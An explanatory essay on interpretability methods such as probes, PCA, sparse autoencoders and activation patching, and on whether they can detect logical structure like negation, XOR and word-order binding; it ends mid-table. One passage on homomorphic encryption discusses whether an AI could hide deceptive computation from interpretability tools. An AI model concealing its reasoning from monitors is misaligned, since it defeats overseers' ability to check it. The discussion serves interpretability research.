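# Statistical interpretability of neural networks and whether it can reveal logical structure

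## How activations are read, and what counts as a logical property

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear step and passes on a new list. A language model does this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and uses the last list to predict the next token. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input or token. In Llama 2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, each activation has 4,096 entries.

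A list of 4,096 activations fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Distances, angles and directions follow the same formulas in both spaces. A researcher can therefore run thousands of sentences through a network, save the activations at one layer, and look for clusters, directions and correlations among the resulting points. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network can use.

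Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. To reverse-engineer a program, one must first divide its memory into variables, because an instruction such as y = x + 5 can't be understood without knowing what x and y stand for. Activations have to be divided into variables for the same reason.

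Statistical methods have found variables for topics, places and moods. Logic deals with things that seem different in kind, such as word order, negation and valid inference, and it is much less obvious that they would appear in a cloud of points. This question bears on an old dispute in cognitive science about whether a neural network that masters language and reasoning must contain symbols, approximates them, or does without them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call these positions implementationalism, limitivism and eliminativism, respectively, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

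### Concepts as directions

Most statistical readings of activations lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes concepts as directions in activation space and adds them together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. McCoy and colleagues give an example with numbers. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). A more general version gives each concept a weight for how strongly it is present:

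h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here a₁ is the direction of the first concept and z₁ is its strength in this text. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose activation might have sizeable weights on France, capital cities and art, and a weight near zero on baseball.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. But the space has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if there are m concepts, and at most k of them are present in any one text, then a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and to read each one off, within a small error, by a weighted sum. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the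 number of neurons. The proof also distinguishes the direction along which a network writes a concept from the direction along which a reader should look for it, which researchers often treat as the same. The two can differ, but the reading direction for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other concepts.

Early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from word vectors, where king − queen was close to man − woman. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, that networks represent some features that way. The strong version is false, since several language models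 place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it doesn't specify which features are represented as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues sensibly propose that a claim should name one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data, and state how much error it tolerates.

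### Five methods on four points

Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations produces the following for four short statements. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Truth value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (2, 1) |
| "Carne" means "meat" | true | (5, 5) |
| "Carne" means "goat" | false | (6, 3) |

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the points vary most. It subtracts the mean activation h̄ and finds the direction w, of length 1, that maximises

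Σ (w · (h − h̄))²

PCA then finds the direction at right angles to w along which the data vary most, and so on. Here the first component runs along (2, 1) and accounts for 80% of the variation. It separates the statements about Paris from those about Spanish but carries no information about truth, which varies only along the second component, (−1, 2). PCA needs no labels, but it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of what the researcher wants to find. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted LLaMA-2 activations for datasets built to vary in little besides truth, and found that true and false statements separated in the first two components.

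Representational similarity analysis compares distances instead of directions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of ways to read language models, traces it to a 2008 paper in neuroscience by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini. The researcher tabulates the distance between every pair of activations, tabulates how far apart the same items should be according to some theory, and correlates the two tables:

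score = corr(Dᵢⱼ of the network, Dᵢⱼ of the theory), over all pairs i < j

With straight-line distance and ordinary correlation, a theory that only topic matters scores 0.98 on the four points, while a theory that only truth matters scores −0.34. So the method can miss a property even when it is easy to read off along one direction.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on activations, that predicts a property from a weighted sum of their numbers:

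p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool to see what each layer of a network contributes. Usually a fitting procedure called logistic regression chooses w and b. Marks and Tegmark also use a recipe that needs no fitting, the difference between the two class means. In the example the true statements average (3, 4) and the false ones (4, 2), so

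w = (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2)

Putting the boundary halfway between the means, at (3.5, 3), gives b = −2.5. The score for an activation (x, y) is then −x + 2y − 2.5. Both true statements score +2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92, and both false ones score −2.5, which corresponds to 0.08.

Probes require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary. Its two steps, in the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, are

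f = ReLU(E h + b) and ĥ = D f + c

The first step turns the activation h into a long list f of component strengths (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), and the second rebuilds the activation from them. Each column of D is one entry in the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write as

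loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the component strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, a large α leaves few components active but loses information, while a small α reconstructs the activation well but gives components that are harder to interpret. Without the ReLU and the sparsity term, the method is closely related to PCA. *Position* (2025) cites the classic result that PCA minimises the reconstruction loss when both steps are linear.

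On the four points, an ideal autoencoder would start from (2, 1) and learn two components, (4, 2) for "about Spanish" and (−1, 2) for "true". Real dictionaries are much larger than the activations they rebuild. The one in *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this type, had 16,384 components for Llama 2 activations of 4,096 numbers. The components come without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one tracks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a further limit, that no reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Topic and truth would have been such a pair if the data had held only the true statement about Spanish and the false one about Paris.

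The four methods described so far only read activations. An intervention edits them while the network runs, to test whether its output changes as predicted. One common kind adds a direction, replacing h with h + w. Adding (−1, 2) to the activation for "carne means goat" gives (5, 5), the same as the activation for "carne means meat". We then have to test whether the network treats the statement as true, because geometry alone can't show this. The other common kind, activation patching, overwrites an activation with one saved from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists its other names, which include interchange intervention and causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. The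 third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried what distinguishes the two prompts.

### Properties that depend on form

Here, a logical property is one that depends on form and not only on which concepts are present. Six kinds are relevant below.

- Order: "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" contain the same parts and make different claims.
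- Negation: putting "not" into "Paris is in France" reverses its truth value, and a second negation restores it.
- Variable binding: after x = 3 and y = 5, the name x goes with 3, although 5 is just as present.
- Entailment and validity: from "all wugs blick" and "Rex is a wug" it follows that Rex blicks, whatever a wug may be.
- Boolean functions: a hallway light with a switch at each end may be on when exactly one switch is up, which is the function called exclusive-or (XOR).
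- Claims about every input: "this network adds any two 8-bit numbers correctly" is false if it gets 65,535 of the 65,536 pairs right.

Logical structure seems hard to study with statistics, and one reason is that a sum has no order. Under the simplest reading of the linear representation hypothesis, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become the vector for "cats" plus the vector for "chase" plus the vector for "dogs". Giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate directions would distinguish the sentences, but it would require a new concept for every pairing of a word with a position, and nothing would connect the two concepts for "cats". McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work like this. They favour tensor product representations, which multiply a vector for each word with a vector for its position before adding.

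Correlation can also be zero where there is a logical relation. In the hallway light example, if all four settings of the two switches are equally common, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on, and knowing only one doesn't help you predict it.

A direction that tracks sentiment in 97% of film reviews is a good sentiment direction, but a rule of inference is invalid if it has even one exception. Logical rules also apply beyond any sample. A valid form covers sentences that nobody has ever written, and a Boolean function of 100 inputs is defined for about 10³⁰ combinations of input values.

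Statistical methods may still work. A network's layers are nonlinear, so they can compute "the subject is cats" or "exactly one switch is up" and represent the result along its own direction, where a probe can find it. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question, and finding such a direction only partly answers it.

### Four tests

Decoding, the easiest test, checks whether a simple model, called a probe, can recover the property from activations it did not see in training. High accuracy needs a comparison, because Belinkov reports that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its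 accuracy mostly reflects its own ability to fit labels.

With such controls in place, a successful probe shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that one consistent direction carries the property. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate two classes even when no single direction reliably turns one into the other. A successful probe also does not show that the network needs the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

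Failure to decode is also weak evidence, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

The next test is whether the decoded property obeys the relevant logical law. For negation the law is that a statement and its negation get opposite values:

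p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

If the word "not" shifts every activation in the four-point example by (2, 1), "Paris is not in France" lands at (3, 4) and scores +2.5, on the "true" side. "Paris is not in Spain" lands at (4, 2) and scores −2.5. The probe therefore gets both negations wrong, even though it classified all four original statements correctly. It was detecting something like "these two names belong together", which matches truth only in statements without "not".

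Real networks show the same pattern in their early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction that reverses on negated statements with one that tracks truth whether or not a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1, but by the middle layers the general one explained more. A probe trained on an early layer such as layer 7 would have looked like a truth detector on any test without negations.

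Obeying a logical law is not enough either. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies the equation for negation exactly, so this test is informative only when combined with decoding. And if an equation holds on ten thousand test pairs, that shows a strong regularity but doesn't prove that the equation holds for every pair.

The third test is whether the reader works on new combinations, which the researcher withholds when building it. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, accuracy was above 95%. McCoy and colleagues fit their approximation to sentences in which "scientist" never appears as the subject, then tested it on sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. The idea behind this test goes back to what Fodor and Pylyshyn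 called systematicity, the fact that a mind that can think "John saw Mary" can also think "Mary saw John".

Success on new combinations is strong evidence against a lookup table. If the direction for "scientist as subject" were unrelated to those for "scientist" and "subject", the reader could not predict it. But the combinations are new only to the reader, and the network may have processed them many times in training. The test is therefore informative about how the network's representations fit together, but not about how well the network would handle unfamiliar input. The result is also limited to the combinations tested, so success with a new subject in a five-word sentence may not carry over to a fifty-word sentence.

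The remaining test is whether the model uses the direction a probe finds, which requires intervening on the activations. Marks and Tegmark show that decoding accuracy cannot replace this test. They took probe directions trained on statements about cities, added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling those statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. The direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers.

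A successful intervention shows that changing this activation, in these contexts, changes the output as predicted. It does not rule out other routes to the same output or show how the network computed the property. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. For example, a network might output "true" only if two activations both carry a "yes". In a run where both carry a "no", copying a "yes" into either one alone changes nothing, so each activation looks irrelevant, but copying a "yes" into both flips the output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures how much patching one place at a time misses in idealised cases. For two places joined by a linear-plus-constant connection, it cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in the class of cubic interactions that the paper considers. For five places, the figure is 71.4%. "And", "or" and "exactly one" are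 all interactions between inputs, so this method can miss the kind of structure that a search for logic is looking for.

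## Two ways activation statistics mislead

Activation statistics can show structure in a network that has learned nothing. If a probe finds negation in a trained network, we therefore learn little about training unless the same probe fails on the network before training. Activation statistics can also almost entirely miss a function that a network computes without error. A method that starts with the largest patterns may never reach logical functions such as exclusive-or (XOR), which trained networks tend to represent faintly.

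### Readable structure in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

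In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They collect cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and maps of the pixels that supposedly drive a decision gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Even causal methods did so, including causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match a network to a proposed algorithm. In their own demonstration, they replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations within each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

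Unlike the salmon, the random network does contain information about what it was shown, so correcting for the number of tests wouldn't fix the problem. Every occurrence of "awful" starts from the same vector, and random weights turn that vector into another one that still differs from the vectors for other words. The average activation therefore reflects which words a sentence contains, and the probe learns from its training labels, rather than from the network, that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

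Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes B copies of the network with new random weights, applies the same method to each copy and records those scores too. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

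With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test compared trained models with 20 random copies on three probing tasks. When predicting the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. For the latitude and longitude of place names, the last layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, were clearly better. I would not read the sentiment result as proof that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers and a test with 20 copies easily misses a small lead.

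The choice of random copy determines what the test can show. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, so the test measured what the trained layers add to those vectors. They also list random rotations of the activations as an option, but an ordinary linear probe does exactly as well after a rotation, so that comparison would be useless for such probes. They consider any such test a minimal requirement, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations, and a random baseline rules out only those that fit a randomised network just as well.

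### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this worry before the salmon comparison, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They kept the network and randomised the labels. Their main task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

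They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any set of tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on arbitrary ones. Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

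*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the design of the control.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. Context never matters in the control task, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag, and the real and control accuracies come from different kinds of task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe has to memorise the labels, transmitting them takes a long message even if the probe ends up accurate, so its size doesn't need to be tuned against a control.

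For logical properties, a simpler precaution is to balance the dataset. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so if both orders appear equally often, memorising words doesn't help a probe tell which animal does the chasing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders use no labels, so a randomised test has to randomise the network or the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the trained models, the same models before training, and models with random weights on the scale of the trained ones. Some of the models with random weights kept the trained word vectors and others did not. As a control, they ran the trained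 models but gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector.

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many components as there are numbers in the activation, with 32 active at a time. For 100 components from each autoencoder, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description based on the texts that activated the component most, then used it to judge which tokens in other texts activated the component. A component counted as interpretable if these judgments were accurate.

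In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model. The control had trained weights but lacked the stable vector for each word that the untrained random models had. High scores therefore seem to depend much more on words having stable vectors than on anything the layers have learned.

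For example, one component from a fully random model responded most strongly to "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and in each case the active token was "Stark". The automatic description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this description would conclude that the network represents an abstract concept.

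Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the models. For each component, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy of these shares,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 for a component that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had components that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

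Linear algebra explains part of the result. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z intact, so an autoencoder can often still find it. Heap and colleagues also ran small simulations with a nonlinear step, in which random networks seemed to make their inputs look even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

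They note that an earlier study of chess-playing models got the opposite result, with autoencoders finding much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest the results differ because concepts in language are often rare and tied to particular words, which need not be true of a chess concept such as a knight fork. Most logical properties are more like the fork than like "Stark". For example, no token marks an inference as valid, although the presence of "not" should be readable in a random network.

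In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder. They first made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were common and others rare, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, finding the common ones and missing the rare ones.

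One study used activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was frozen at random values or kept close to its random starting values. These versions nearly matched the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a single component (0.69 against 0.72). They also matched them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

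The comparison is less damning than it first appears, because the closest matches came mostly from dictionaries whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. With fully frozen random directions, the causal editing score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. Still, 0.6 is high for random directions. The dictionary had 73,728 of them, and the editing procedure learns which ones to swap, so some selection will come close to whatever the network uses. A successful edit with a dictionary component is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that component as a unit.

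### XOR by hand

XOR is the simplest function that can be present and hard to see. Its four cases, with the product of the inputs added, are:

| a | b | a XOR b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a and a XOR b are both 1 in one case out of four, and each is 1 half the time. Their covariance is

1/4 − (1/2)(1/2) = 0

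The same holds for b, so neither input correlates with XOR. A linear probe on both inputs cannot compute XOR either. A probe with weights u and v and constant c would need c < 0 and u + v + c < 0 for the two cases where XOR is 0, and u + c > 0 and v + c > 0 for the other two. Adding the first pair gives u + v + 2c < 0, and adding the second pair gives u + v + 2c > 0, which is a contradiction.

With the product as a third coordinate, the problem disappears:

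a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

One neuron can compute the product, since ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab in all four cases. After that layer, a linear probe can read XOR perfectly.

Perfect probe accuracy doesn't show how large the pattern is. As with truth in the four-statement example, a probe could read XOR perfectly even if the first principal component contained no information about it.

### Functions that networks learn but barely show

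*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) measured this effect in trained networks. The researchers trained a small four-layer network to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which extends XOR to four inputs, so knowing any three of them doesn't help predict the answer. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The trained network got both features right on every held-out example.

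In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then predicted the activations in the last layer before the output from each feature's value, and measured how much of the variance the prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. The output step treats the two features alike, so the difference doesn't reflect their importance to the task. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters that match the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. When the researchers kept only the top two components, accuracy on the easy feature was perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

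Although the hard feature accounted for only a small share of the variance, adding or subtracting its direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. This also took a smaller push than the easy feature needed. The easy feature, which dominates the plot, was at least 98% decodable from the same layer of an untrained network, whereas the hard feature, which is almost invisible there, was learned only through training.

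Learning order partly explains the gap in variance between easy and hard features. Networks usually learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance.

The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear function. XOR is true when "x or y" holds and "x and y" does not. It is also true when "x but not y" holds or "y but not x" does. Networks that use these two recipes have different intermediate neurons:

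| x, y | Neurons for "or" and "and" | Neurons for "only x" and "only y" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The "or/and" network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activation, while the "only" network does this for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither network's activations can be fully computed from the other's. By contrast, all the simple ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation. A large network can combine several ways of computing a hard function, which spreads the variance over many directions.

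To account for every way the network might compute a feature, Lampinen and colleagues gave each possible pattern of the relevant inputs its own label and predicted the activations from those labels. Any function of those inputs is linear in the labels. This analysis alone left a large gap between easy and hard features, but the gap closed when the hard feature was also trained first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. But the analysis requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and a researcher studying a language model usually doesn't know that.

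Representational similarity analysis is the method most affected by the variety of ways networks can compute the same function. For the two XOR codes in the table, correlating the six pairwise distances gives a score of −0.79, although the two networks compute the same function. The trained networks also gave surprising results. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same pair of hard features sometimes looked less like each other than like networks that computed only easy features. Replacing straight-line distance with the angle between activations didn't change the overall pattern.

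Sparse autoencoders are prone to the same bias, because their training rewards them for reconstructing large patterns. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance, as one ordinary autoencoder on Gemma did, could miss a function that accounts for 5% of the variance, and the score would not show the omission. Interventions alone don't solve the problem either, because researchers usually intervene on directions that a probe, PCA or clustering has already found.

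The bias sometimes favours structure. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets. In the part that processes the input, maximum nesting depth explained more variance than any other feature they measured, although a simpler feature explained the most just before the output. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour even though colour was easier to learn. A feature's share of the variance also depends on how common it is and when the network has to output it. That share is therefore a poor guide to the feature's role, and can overstate or understate it.

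### Encryption as the limiting case

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption to show how far activations and computation can come apart in principle. This is a way of encrypting data so that a computer can calculate with it without decrypting it. A toy version works for XOR. Hide the bits a and b by XORing them with fresh random key bits k and m. A machine that sees only the hidden bits can compute

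(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR m) = (a XOR b) XOR (k XOR m)

Someone who knows the keys can recover a XOR b from the result. Without the keys, each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the original bit, so no probe on it can do better than chance. Fully homomorphic encryption schemes extend this from XOR to any circuit of additions and multiplications. A system built this way could reason systematically while every intermediate step looked like noise.

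*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, by Dmitry Vaintrob, responds to a general form of the argument, that an AI could hide deception from any tool. Vaintrob accepts that networks are expressive enough to do this, but argues that training finds a special class of algorithms, which there is no reason to expect to be as cryptographic as possible. Similarly, people verify important real computer programs even though no method can verify arbitrary ones.

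This is a plausibility argument, and Vaintrob presents it as one. There are two further reasons to think it is right about ordinary training. Lampinen and colleagues observe that homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, which would also be a disadvantage in a network with limited capacity. And when a network's answer is a weighted sum of its last activations, as in their experiments, the answer must be linearly readable from those activations, so encryption could hide only the earlier steps. The example therefore shows that a computation need not leave readable traces, but it gives little reason to expect unreadable computations in trained networks.

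### XORs that nobody trained for

Trained networks also contain functions that seem to have no use. In January 2024 Sam Marks, who had written *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, set out to refute a claim by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah had said that if a language model represents two features linearly, it will also represent their XOR linearly, even when it has no obvious reason to. Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reports that the experiments supported Shah. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs of unrelated features.

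In the discussion that followed, one reader tried to repeat the result on a different model by putting "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews and probing for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. The probes got over 90% accuracy on each feature alone but at most 75% on the XOR. A score of 75% is no evidence of XOR, because on balanced data "a or b" agrees with "a XOR b" in three cases out of four, and a linear probe can compute "or" from the two features. A probe for XOR therefore has to beat 75% rather than 50%. Pythia-70M did so only in its last layer, at step 16,000 of training.

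Marks also reran the experiments on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some accuracies fell below 50% because of a flaw in how the data had been split. If true and false statements about India are equally common overall, and the training set happens to contain more true ones, the test set must contain more false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with true statements will then do worse than chance on the test set.

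The leading explanation for the XORs was interference. A network that computes many features with the same parts will compute a slightly differently when b is present. If the activation is

h = a·u + b·v + ab·d

then the small extra term ab·d supplies the product that makes XOR linear. Almost any nonlinear neuron has this effect. Take a neuron with arbitrary weights, n = ReLU(0.9a + 0.4b − 0.6). Its values for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and

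2.5a + b − 5n

equals a XOR b in all four cases. No training is involved. A probe that reads XOR from a language model has therefore not shown that the model computes XOR for any purpose, and the comparison with random networks is as necessary here as it was for sentiment.

Other readers thought the XORs might be useful. An early layer might compute many combinations of features so that later layers can use whichever ones turn out to be needed. Marks replied that the model would then need some way to limit how many it computes, because 100 features have 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true. Some XORs, such as those involving the word "not", may be useful to compute, while the rest are by-products that weaken as more features are combined.

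In practice, a probe trained on narrow data may learn the wrong feature. Suppose the probe is meant to detect a, and an unrelated feature b is always 0 in the training set. Then a and a XOR b have identical labels, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, and a probe that learned the XOR gives wrong answers. Marks concluded that a probe might need training data that varies in every feature the model represents. Shah replied that basic features are more prominent than their XORs, which makes the problem less severe.

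A probe for a that is trained only on data where b = 0 can still work when b = 1 if a is more prominent in the activations than a XOR b. Suppose the gap between "no" and "yes" is 3 along the axis for a and 1 along the axis for a XOR b. With b = 0, the two classes lie at (0, 0) and (3, 1), so the difference-of-means probe has weights (3, 1) and a threshold of 5. With b = 1, the case a = 1 moves to (3, 0) and scores 9, while a = 0 moves to (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe still classifies both correctly. If both gaps were 1, the two cases would get the same score and the probe could not separate them. The same bias that hides hard functions from PCA therefore lets a probe trained on narrow data keep working, and a researcher can check whether the bias is strong enough by testing the probe on data where b varies.

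## Word order: binding words to positions

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum of word vectors. Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum whichever animal does the chasing. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of recording which word goes with which position.

### Multiplying words by positions

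Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying before adding. A sentence becomes a set of pairs, each consisting of a filler (such as "cats") and a role (such as subject). Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r, so a filler vector of length n and a role vector of length m give a grid of n × m numbers. The code for the whole sentence is the sum of the grids:

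T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

In a two-dimensional example, the fillers are cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The example omits the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The entry in row i, column j of each grid is the i-th number of the filler times the j-th number of the role.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cat ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
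| dog ⊗ object | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
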